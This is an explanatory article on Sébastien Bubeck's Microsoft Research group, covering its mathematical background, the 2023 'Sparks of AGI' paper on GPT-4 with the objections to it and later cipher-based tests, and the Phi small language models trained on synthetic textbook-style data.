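# Microsoft's Phi team and the authors of the "Sparks of AGI" paper

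## Who the researchers were and how they came to test GPT-4

The Machine Learning Foundations group was a team of mathematicians and computer scientists at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington. Sébastien Bubeck led it, and its other main members were Ronen Eldan, Yuanzhi Li, Yin Tat Lee, Suriya Gunasekar and Yi Zhang. In March 2023, all of them except Gunasekar, along with nine co-authors, published a paper reporting "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in OpenAI's language model GPT-4. AGI means an AI system with the breadth of human intellectual ability. Members of the group then built Phi, a family of small language models trained largely on text generated by other models. Bubeck moved to OpenAI in October 2024, and by September 2026 he led its mathematics team.

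Before 2022, the researchers were known mainly for proving theorems. In a podcast interview (Microsoft Research, 2018), Bubeck said that the artificial intelligence described in media reports "doesn't exist yet" and that his group's job was to find the mathematical tools the field still lacked.

### Bandits, convex bodies and deep learning theory

Bubeck came to Microsoft in 2014 after three years as an assistant professor at Princeton, according to his Microsoft Research profile. He joined the Theory Group, and around 2017 half of that group became Machine Learning and Optimization, the forerunner of Machine Learning Foundations.

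His first research problem was the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide with each coin whether to stay with the best machine so far or try another. A website choosing which advertisement to show each visitor has the same problem. Researchers score a strategy by its regret, or how much worse it does over T rounds than always making the best single choice. With a handful of machines, good strategies keep regret to about √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

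An open question since 2004 was whether the same holds when the choices form a continuum and the loss varies over them like the height of a bowl (a convex function). Bubeck and several colleagues, including Eldan, first proved that regret of order √T was possible, but they did not find a strategy that achieved it. Yin Tat Lee arrived as an intern in the summer of 2016, and he and Bubeck, later joined by Eldan, found an efficient algorithm. So three of the researchers who later tested GPT-4 had already worked together for years.

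Convex optimization, the search for the lowest point of such a bowl, was Lee's main field and Bubeck's second. The basic method, gradient descent, computes the slope at the current point and takes a step downhill. Engineers train neural networks the same way, although a network's error surface is not a simple bowl. Lee and Bubeck explained momentum, a technique that reuses earlier slopes to speed up the descent, geometrically. When Lee joined the University of Washington, its computer science department credited him and his co-authors with the fastest known algorithms for linear programming and for maximum flow, the problem of finding how much can pass through a network of limited capacity (UW CSE, 2016).

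Eldan was a professor at the Weizmann Institute in Israel who worked on high-dimensional probability, which deals with systems that have very many degrees of freedom. A central problem in the field is the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture of 1993. Eldan (2021), in *Localization, stochastic localization, and Chen's recent breakthrough on the Kannan-Lovasz-Simonivits conjecture*, describes the problem as how to cut a convex body into two pieces of equal volume with the smallest possible interface. The conjecture is that a flat cut always comes within a constant factor of the best, whatever the dimension. The answer bears on how quickly an algorithm can explore the body by moving through it at random.

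Eldan developed stochastic localization, a method that multiplies a distribution, step by step, by a randomly moving Gaussian factor until the distribution is easy to analyse. Lee and Santosh Vempala built on it in a paper in the Annals of Mathematics. In *Recent progress on the KLS conjecture and Eldan’s stochastic localization scheme* (2021), the statistician Yuansi Chen named it as the main proof technique behind his near-solution to the KLS conjecture. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine, for *Statistics Postdoc Tames Decades-Old Geometry Problem* (2021), that computer science did not need the full conjecture to get the full benefit.

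Li, Gunasekar and Zhang had worked more directly on neural networks. Li had also joined Bubeck, Lee and Mark Sellke in 2019 to solve the problem of chasing convex bodies, in which a player must move into a new convex region each round without travelling much further than someone who knew the whole sequence in advance. Gunasekar came to Microsoft from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, according to her page, *Suriya Gunasekar*. In her best-known papers, she studied why gradient descent tends to settle on simple solutions when many fit the data equally well. Zhang had studied why networks large enough to memorise their training data still do well on new data.

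### The law of robustness

The group's most discussed result about neural networks before GPT-4 also concerned their size. It began with adversarial examples, in which a barely visible change to a picture causes an image classifier to mislabel it, for instance by labeling a giraffe "gerbil". Bubeck and colleagues were trying to prove theorems about this failure in 2019 when they noticed a connection with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is the usual measure of a model's size. "We were studying adversarial examples — and then scale imposed itself on us," Bubeck said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022).

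Classical theory needs about n parameters to fit n data points. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit needs about n × d, where d is the number of coordinates in each input (784 for an image of 784 pixels). They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits noisy data more closely than the noise warrants, with an average squared error at least ε below the noise level σ². Then, up to logarithmic factors,

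L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p).

With one parameter per data point, L must be at least of order √d, which is about 28 for those small images. L can stay constant as the dimension grows only when p reaches nd.

The short proof starts with one fixed function and data with random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions a smooth function stays close to its average almost everywhere, a property called isoperimetry, so it cannot be near +1 on one large region and near −1 on another. One of the two regions has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance that the function matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). After rounding, a family with p parameters behaves like roughly exp(p) separate functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). That chance is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/p). No one can improve the bound by much, because a sum of smooth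 bumps, one centred on each data point, fits everything with only n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to real images, in a passage they called "highly speculative". For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they put the effective dimension between 15 and 150, which implies that a network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by others, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimate is closer to those results than the classical rule's prediction of tens of thousands, but the tenfold range in the assumed dimension made agreement more likely. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers were then training for robustness had 100 million to 1 billion.

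The theorem assumed weights of moderate size, so it left open the original conjecture of Bubeck, Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj, which covered two-layer networks with weights of any size. Shmalo (2026) proved that conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for networks built from piecewise-linear units, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Tobias Peter (2026) extended the law to several other kinds of data, and for one of them used recent progress on the KLS conjecture, which Eldan had worked on earlier. Peter also points to work showing that some simple models stay fragile however many parameters they have.

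Capable small models such as Phi are consistent with the law, which applies to smooth fitting below the noise level. A language model can answer questions well without fitting its data that way.

### How a language model is made

GPT-4 is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers give the network text with the next token hidden, compare its prediction with the actual token, and slightly adjust the network's parameters to make that token more probable. They repeat this over huge amounts of text. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

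After pretraining, a model continues the text it is given and may not answer a question. Developers change its behavior through fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller, chosen dataset. They may train it on example answers to requests or use people's ratings of its replies. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Some developers also release open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and run it, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4's.

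Bubeck's group had begun experimenting with its own language models, far smaller than GPT-4, about a year before the release. In a 2023 interview for Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, he described an experiment from a project called LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations). The group trained one network only on systems of linear equations and a second on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Both did well on systems with three variables, but only the second could also handle four or five. Bubeck's explanation was that the varied data had forced the second network to learn more general principles, but the experiment established only the difference in performance.

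Bubeck called this approach the physics of AI. He argued that anyone who wants to understand the phases of water should study pure water in a laboratory before studying a waterfall. In his talk *Physics of AI*, he paired such controlled experiments with mathematical models simple enough to analyse by hand. The group that built Phi later took the name Physics of AGI.

### Early access to GPT-4

The group got access to GPT-4 through Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested more than a billion dollars. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, people from OpenAI came to Redmond to demonstrate an early version of GPT-4. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told Microsoft Research (2023) that Greg Brockman of OpenAI ran the demonstration and that the model was then codenamed Davinci 3. It answered questions from a school biology exam and, when Brockman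 asked for reasons, gave a correct chain of causes and effects. Lee had regarded such systems as machines for finding correlations, and had been uneasy about how much money Microsoft was putting into them. He asked his colleague Eric Horvitz where the causal analysis was coming from, but Horvitz had no idea.

A limited number of Microsoft researchers then received access, on condition that they sign non-disclosure agreements. Their work was also partly commercial, because Microsoft was preparing to put the model into its products, including a new version of its search engine, Bing. The researchers could discuss what they saw only with others who had access, so a small group met every Friday in a conference room to compare results, as several of them recalled in *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a June 2023 episode of the radio show This American Life.

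Eldan was sceptical at first. He thought language models were like a person who can bluff through a few minutes of conversation on any subject, and that better models would just bluff for longer. He tested this idea in long mathematical conversations with GPT-4, looking for the point where the bluff would fail, and told This American Life that he felt he was "running out of ammo". Bubeck started with mathematical puzzles and poetry, but after each good answer he wondered whether the model had found it on the internet. So he moved on to requests he thought nobody had made before, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language for mathematical diagrams.

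Unlike in the LEGO experiments, the testers did not know what text the model had been trained on, and they could not retrain it with one ingredient changed. OpenAI also kept changing the model during testing, and Peter Lee said that it made up facts less and less often as the months went by. All fourteen "Sparks of AGI" authors eventually came to similar conclusions, but they had spent months comparing notes under a secrecy agreement, so their consensus is weaker evidence than fourteen separate verdicts would be.

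### Why existing tests did not settle the matter

Researchers normally compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If a model's training data contains those questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination, the benchmark loses its value because a high score may reflect memory. Google had placed an identifying code in its BIG-bench suite to guard against this. Bubeck reported that GPT-4 had memorized the code and concluded that it had been trained on the whole suite. Memorizing the code shows only that the training data included some text containing it, but that was reason enough to distrust GPT-4's BIG-bench scores.

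Bubeck said that GPT-4 did extremely well on practice interviews for software engineers, but he warned against concluding that a company could hire it. Interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because people do, but GPT-4 started each session with no memory of earlier ones.

AGI had no standard test, not even a flawed one. The definition refers to breadth but does not specify which abilities count or how well a system must perform in each. Ira Glass, the presenter of This American Life, noted that scientists had no agreed definition of human intelligence in a computer. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that people recognise intelligence when they see it but struggle to define it. His working standard was whether a system could discuss and reason about any topic, use tools and interact with people. By that standard he credited GPT-4 with general intelligence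 in lower case, but he did not capitalise the term, partly because GPT-4 lacked memory and could not easily learn new concepts.

Bubeck named one achievement that would leave no ambiguity: proving a theorem that no human knew how to prove. GPT-4 could not do that in March 2023, but he thought it plausible that a later model would, perhaps with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. He wondered what mathematicians would make of a proof that passed the check but none of them could understand.

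## The 2023 paper that saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4

Bubeck and thirteen co-authors published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4* in March 2023, the month OpenAI released the model. The paper is about 155 pages long, and much of it is GPT-4's output. AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* quotes the abstract's central claim that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system".

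The group defined intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. They reported that GPT-4 came "strikingly close to human-level performance" on new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. But they also wrote that its patterns of intelligence were "decidedly not human-like" (quoted in Down To Earth, *Artificial intelligence GPT-4 shows ‘sparks’ of common sense, human-like reasoning, finds Microsoft*).

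### Tasks without a known answer

The group mostly avoided benchmarks because GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training. According to Synced's *Microsoft Does a Deep Dive on GPT-4, Finds "Sparks of AGI"*, they borrowed an approach from psychology, inventing tasks and then probing whether the answers were consistent and correct. The model they tested took in and produced text, and had not been trained on images.

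Bubeck gave Microsoft Research another reason for working this way. Many of the abilities he cared about have no single right answer. Suppose a benchmark task is to write a positive film review, and the reference answer is a review written by a person. If the model writes a different review, the scorer can't tell from the mismatch which is better.

For one of the invented tasks, a puzzle about physical common sense, the group asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier model, suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat on a table and arranging the eggs on it in a 3-by-3 square. The laptop would go on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap with its point facing up. Bubeck told This American Life that this was "absolutely the right answer"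 and that it was not online.

The answer draws on facts that the question leaves out, such as that eggs are fragile and a laptop is flat. Its novelty is harder to judge, because a puzzle with a new list of objects can still resemble older stacking puzzles, and the researchers could not search GPT-4's training text for those.

Bubeck's unicorn became the paper's best-known example. GPT-4 wrote code in TikZ, the diagram language he had chosen, to draw an oval body, four rectangular legs with small squares for hooves, a mane, and an oval head with a yellow triangle for the horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorised a unicorn. So the researchers deleted the lines that drew the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, gave the code to a new session of GPT-4, and asked it to add the horn. It put the horn on the head. A memorised drawing would not have been enough,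 because the horn now belonged in a different place.

The group also made the same request three times over a month, while OpenAI was still training the model, and the drawings became more sophisticated. This is consistent with the model improving, but language models pick tokens partly at random, so drawings from the same version can also differ. Three drawings are too few to tell whether the change came from training or chance.

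The same caution applies to any comparison with the released model. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful than the one its researchers had tested. If the public version drew a worse unicorn, safety training might have reduced the model's ability, but one drawing could not establish that. Testing it would require many drawings from versions that differed only in that training, rated by judges who did not know which version had produced each drawing.

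Other tests varied in how well they ruled out memorized answers. Peter Lee asked GPT-4 about two men and a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves, and both come back. GPT-4 answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket, Mark and the cat think it is in the box, and the box and the basket think nothing because they are not sentient. Psychologists use this kind of question to find out whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. The test is well known, so GPT-4's training data probably included many versions of it.

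Bubeck said GPT-4 could solve a problem using an API (a set of commands through which one program uses another) that he had just made up and described to it in writing. The model was less likely to have memorised how to use an invented tool. In another test, GPT-4 had access to a calendar and email. It checked when its user was free, wrote to the other guests, booked a dinner and sent the user the details.

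Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times story, describes some of the researchers' stranger requests. They asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for president. These combinations are unlikely to appear in the training text, although their separate elements are common.

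### The weaknesses the group reported

The group thought GPT-4 did many things badly because it wrote one token at a time and couldn't go back to change earlier ones. In Bubeck's favourite demonstration, he took a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asked GPT-4 to change one digit so that the total would change in a particular way.

Raising the 3 by one adds 7 to the total, raising the 7 in the first product by one adds 3, raising the 27 by one adds 21, and raising the 21 by one adds 27. If the total has to rise by 27, changing 21 to 22 solves the problem. A person finds this by trying the changes before answering. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and only then worked out the consequences. The wrong choice was then part of the text it had to continue, and it made more mistakes to justify that choice.

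GPT-4 also made errors in simple addition. It did somewhat better when the researchers asked it to print every step, but it often skipped one. It was terrible at tic-tac-toe. It stated with complete confidence that there was a McDonald's near gate C2 at Seattle airport, when the restaurant was at B3. The researchers also listed poorly calibrated confidence and sensitivity to the wording of a request among its faults.

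Bubeck thought some invented facts would be easier to eliminate than others. If GPT-4 added something false to a summary, a second session of the model could compare the summary with the original and catch the error, and he expected a full solution soon. Questions about the world at large, such as the one about the airport, had no source text to compare with, and he said nobody knew yet how to fix false answers to them.

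These weaknesses matter for the paper's main claim because the group's definition of intelligence includes planning and learning from experience. By their own account, GPT-4 was poor at planning, and it retained nothing from one session to the next. The word "incomplete" therefore referred to a large gap, and whether GPT-4's other abilities qualified it as AGI depended on how much weight a reader gave to breadth.

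### Objections to the paper

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments, because the version of GPT-4 in the paper was never public and OpenAI kept the training data secret. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, titled his reply *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?* The group had used novel tasks to address the secrecy about the data, and after the release anyone could check the general picture of GPT-4's abilities by putting similar questions to the public model. They still could not check the paper's particular results or rule out that the training text contained something close to a given task.

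Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the paper was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the introduction describes the approach as subjective and informal, and states that it may not meet rigorous scientific standards. Bubeck and Peter Lee said they had been unsure how to describe the system's behavior and settled on "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

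Microsoft had a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, so it stood to gain from the claim. OpenAI did too, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI". A commercial interest is a reason to distrust the choice of title and examples, where an informal study gives researchers the most freedom, but it does not make the observations false. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, credited the paper with "some interesting phenomena" but said it also made "some really over-the-top claims". Ringer worried that talk of highly intelligent systems leads people to trust them even when they are deeply flawed.

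The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attacked the paper's definition of intelligence in "A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella", a 2023 episode of their podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. "Sparks of AGI" took the definition from a statement signed by 52 psychologists, which The Wall Street Journal published in December 1994 in response to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about differences in IQ between groups of Americans. The signatories asserted that IQ tests are not biased against Black Americans and that average scores differ between racial groups. Bender called this "flat out racism". She sided with researchers who argue that the tests partly measure how comfortable a child is with the way white middle-class families talk.

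The sentence Bubeck's group borrowed lists mental abilities and makes no claim about race. They could have cited a similar list from elsewhere without changing any of their results. Bender's other criticism is harder to answer. She said the paper had no construct validity, meaning nobody had shown that the tests measured what they were supposed to. A bar exam is meant to check whether a person has the knowledge a lawyer needs, but a language model's pass may not show the same thing. Bubeck had made much the same point about job interviews, but his group's new tests have the same problem. A sensible written answer about stacking eggs is evidence of physical understanding only if models that give such answers also do well on other physical problems, and the group had not measured that. Bender told her listeners she had only skimmed the paper, but this objection does not depend on its details.

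The examples were also selected by fourteen people who spent months looking for revealing ones. A striking success proves that the model can do a task at least once, which was enough to undermine Eldan's original idea that it was only bluffing. It does not show how often the model would succeed, or how it would do on a slightly different task. Several researchers told This American Life that many of the experiments needed to establish intelligence had yet to be done.

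### A controlled test with ciphers

Six months later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues ran experiments of that kind on the released GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression is the technical name for next-token prediction. The five researchers, all at Princeton, argued that people had been testing language models as if they were human, and so had mostly found the abilities that models share with humans. They instead asked where pretraining on next-token prediction should make models perform poorly. They expected GPT-4 to do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones, and worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text.

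Their main example was a cipher called rot-13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "Stay" becomes "Fgnl". Internet users write in it to hide spoilers. Decoding takes a fixed rule, and someone who can apply the rule to one sentence can apply it to any other. A model that finds the most probable output for a given input has in effect to maximise

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

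The last factor, the probability of the sentence on its own, should not matter here, because only one sentence matches the coded text and P(input | output) is zero for all the others. But a trained network estimates P(input | output) imperfectly, so several similar sentences keep some probability, and the most ordinary one has an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that GPT-4's errors should look as if it computed these two factors, not that it does.

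To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words within each sentence of the second set, except the first and last. They used an older model, GPT-2, to confirm that the sets differed in probability. The coded versions were about equally probable, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the probability of the answers.

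GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. Its mistakes were often small and tended toward more likely wording, as predicted. When the researchers replaced one word in an ordinary sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling, GPT-4 produced the expected word more often than the word actually in the text. For example, it decoded a bridge "of their owl" as a bridge "of their own".

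The pattern held across other tasks, whether the researchers varied the probability of the answer or how common the task was:

| Task | GPT-4's accuracy, common case | GPT-4's accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (shuffled sentence) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (answer is an ordinary sentence) | 53% (answer is an unlikely sentence) |
| Form a word from one letter of each word given | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
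| Apply a linear function | 33% (9/5 x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (7/5 x + 31) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |

Two checks support the explanation. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a list of 1,000 words correctly, so its failures at ciphers were not due to a lack of information about letters. It also sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Web pages mention those two orders about equally often, but they mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse.

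McCoy and colleagues asked for direct answers, without the step-by-step prompts that often raise accuracy, and claimed only that some cases are harder for language models than others. They also acknowledged that Bubeck's group had devoted a section to the limits of next-word prediction.

Their cipher experiment weakens the inference from one success to a general ability. That inference is usually safe with a person, but GPT-4 could decode one sentence perfectly and then fail on another that needed exactly the same rule. Their results do not refute GPT-4's success with the unicorn or the egg puzzle. Drawing a unicorn in TikZ is itself a rare task, and GPT-4 managed it. Scoring may explain part of the difference between the drawing and cipher results, since many drawings pass as a unicorn, while a single wrong word spoils a decoded sentence.

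### Later debates and newer models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the company's first model explicitly optimised for reasoning. McCoy's team gave it many of the same tests for *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did substantially better than earlier models on many of them, but it still did better on probable text and common tasks than on improbable text and rare tasks.

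That December Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, faced McCoy in the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), subtitled "Sparks versus embers". The motion was that the current way of scaling up language models was enough to produce the new proof techniques needed for major open conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. This was much easier to test than whether GPT-4 had sparks of AGI, and it was close to the standard Bubeck had named in 2023.

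Bubeck debated Bender on March 25, 2025, at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. The event, *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), addressed the older question of whether language models really understand. Bender and her co-authors had introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to their meaning, and the museum titled its own account of the debate *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). Better scores cannot settle the dispute by themselves, because Bender objects to treating scores as evidence of understanding.

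Planning has changed the most since 2023. Bubeck said then that next-word prediction might be good enough for training, but that a model would need "a slightly different system" when it generated text, so that it could plan and revisit its mistakes. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), language models can now carry out many, though not all, long and complicated tasks without human oversight. They have also passed the limit Bubeck described in mathematics by proving theorems that no human had proved.

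Researchers still disagree about the weaknesses that remain. Three years after ChatGPT's release, Marcus argued in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that language models' recurring technical problems are inherent to the technology, though he expected AGI to come by some other route. Before leaving Meta in 2025, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI.

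## The Phi models and the case for training on textbook-like data

While the group was testing GPT-4, two of its members, Eldan and Li, were training models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. In *TinyStories* (2023), they asked how small a language model can be and still write coherent English. Models with around 125 million parameters rarely produced more than a few consistent words, even after long training on web text. This may be because English requires a larger network, or because the web covers so many subjects that a small network has no capacity left for grammar and logic.

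To find out, Eldan and Li needed text that kept the grammar, simple facts and reasoning of English but covered much less of the world. Eldan thought of children's stories after reading one to his five-year-old daughter, according to Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age*. When he asked GPT-4 for stories suitable for four-year-olds, about a fifth involved children who go to the park and are scared of the slides. So he made a list of about 1,500 simple words and wrote a program that picked a noun, a verb and an adjective at random for each story. He prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to use all three, often with an extra requirement such as a dialogue or a bad ending. This produced about two million varied stories.

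Eldan and Li trained models of 1 to 33 million parameters on them, typically in less than a day. In one test story, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. Continuing the story, a model with 28 million parameters had Jane find the soup too bitter, and Tom apologise and bring her bread and cheese. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, had Jane ask for more and Tom reply, "Go away, I like my soup old and fresh!" The smallest models still failed at simple logic. When Lily's mother refused to get her a dog, a model with 2.5 million parameters had Lily ask for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

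GPT-4 graded the stories as if a student had written them. Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that GPT-4 might favour models it had helped to train, though he did not expect this to distort comparisons among the small models themselves. The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker evidence, because nobody had trained GPT-2 to write for toddlers. But the small models' fluency shows that the breadth of web text was a large part of the problem.

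### Textbooks and exercises for phi-1

The group next tried the idea on programming. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (June 2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues presented phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes short Python functions. Its design was conventional, but its training data was new. They argued that most public code is poor teaching material because it depends on other files, does little except set options, or buries its one interesting step in a badly documented function.

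The team started with 35 million files of Python code and programming questions from the web, about 35 billion tokens. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of these files for their educational value to a beginner. The team trained a simple classifier to predict the ratings, ran it on the rest, and kept about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote up to a billion tokens of Python textbooks. The team varied the topic and the intended reader to avoid repetition. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises with solutions, another 180 million tokens.

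Pretraining made about eight passes over the filtered code and the textbooks and took just under four days on eight Nvidia A100 chips. Fine-tuning on the exercises took seven more hours.

The team used two benchmarks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of their training data, already contained solutions to many existing ones. The model receives the name of a function and a description of its task, such as adding 1 to every number in a list. The code it writes is then run on several tests and must pass all of them.

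The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of a model's n attempts at a problem succeed, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For pass@1 this is just c/n, so a model that succeeds in 34 of 200 attempts scores 0.17 on the problem. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

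Austin, Odena and colleagues introduced the other benchmark, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). It has 974 tasks for entry-level programmers, 500 of them reserved for testing, and each task has three test cases.

phi-1 achieved a pass@1 of 50.6% on HumanEval and 55.5% on MBPP. Before the exercises, its HumanEval score was 29%; the team gave no earlier score for MBPP. GPT-3.5, which had written the textbooks, scored 47% on HumanEval, and GPT-4 scored 67%. All such scores are somewhat generous. When the researchers behind *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to HumanEval, nearly every model they tried did worse.

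A smaller version with 350 million parameters gives the best view of what each dataset contributed:

| Training data | HumanEval score | Problems solved, of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% | 20 |
| Filtered code | 17.7% | 29 |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% | 33 |
| The same, then exercises | 45% | about 74 |

Despite the paper's title, the exercises helped more than the textbooks, adding about forty solved problems compared with four. The exercises have the same form as HumanEval, a description followed by a function, so they may have taught the model the format of the test as well as programming. Gunasekar and colleagues responded to this kind of concern with examples in which phi-1 wrote better programs for games and graphical interfaces after fine-tuning, using software libraries that the exercises did not cover. They chose those examples themselves and did not measure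 how often the improvement occurred.

### What phi-1 cost to train

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule for estimating the cost of training. For each token, a computer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make the prediction, and about twice as many again to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore about

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model sees, including repeats. phi-1 saw about 51 billion tokens in pretraining:

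6 × (1.3 × 10⁹) × (51 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations.

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, described an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters. They trained it on a trillion tokens and then on 35 billion more of Python:

6 × (15.5 × 10⁹) × (1.035 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.6 × 10²² operations.

StarCoder took about 240 times as much computation to train as phi-1, yet it scored lower on both HumanEval (33.6%) and MBPP (52.7%). Fine-tuning on the exercises added at most about 6% to phi-1's training computation.

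The comparison makes phi-1 look better than it should, partly because StarCoder was trained on more than 80 programming languages and phi-1 on only one. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and of running them to write and rate phi-1's data. A developer who already has access to a strong model can ignore the cost of training it, but phi-1 does not show that a developer without one could get the same result cheaply.

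### Synthetic text against web text

phi-1.5 had the same design and size as phi-1, but its subject was common sense. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on science, daily life and other people's thoughts, which they generated from 20,000 chosen topics. The only human-written text left in the training data was phi-1's 6 billion tokens of filtered code. They also trained one model on filtered web data alone and another on a mixture.

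| Benchmark | Filtered web only | Almost all synthetic (phi-1.5) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | under 3% | 40.2% | 44.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% |

The synthetic text helped most with arithmetic and programming and made no difference on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues thought relies more on memorised knowledge. Adding web text to the synthetic text improved programming further. But the mixed model was trained on 300 billion tokens and phi-1.5 on only 150 billion, so the extra training may account for part of that gain.

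The team also hoped that synthetic text would make a model less likely to produce abusive text. They wrote 86 provocative prompts and graded the answers by hand. phi-1.5 failed on 34 of them, compared with 54 for Meta's Llama 2 and 50 for Falcon, both with 7 billion parameters. phi-1.5 did better without safety training, but its failure rate of 40% is still high.

### From Phi-2 to the reasoning models

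Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, followed in December 2023. Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* lists Bubeck, Eldan, Gunasekar, Lee, Li and Zhang among its contributors. Microsoft said the model matched or beat models up to 25 times its size, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft debuts 2.7B-parameter Phi-2 model that outperforms many larger language models* (2023). The developers returned to web text, filtered for quality, alongside the synthetic data.

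For Phi-3, released in April 2024, the team filtered web data more heavily. They removed even true information, such as the result of a particular football match, to leave more of a small model's capacity for reasoning. The smallest version, Phi-3-mini, had 3.8 billion parameters and could run on a phone. According to Microsoft Research, it rivalled GPT-3.5.

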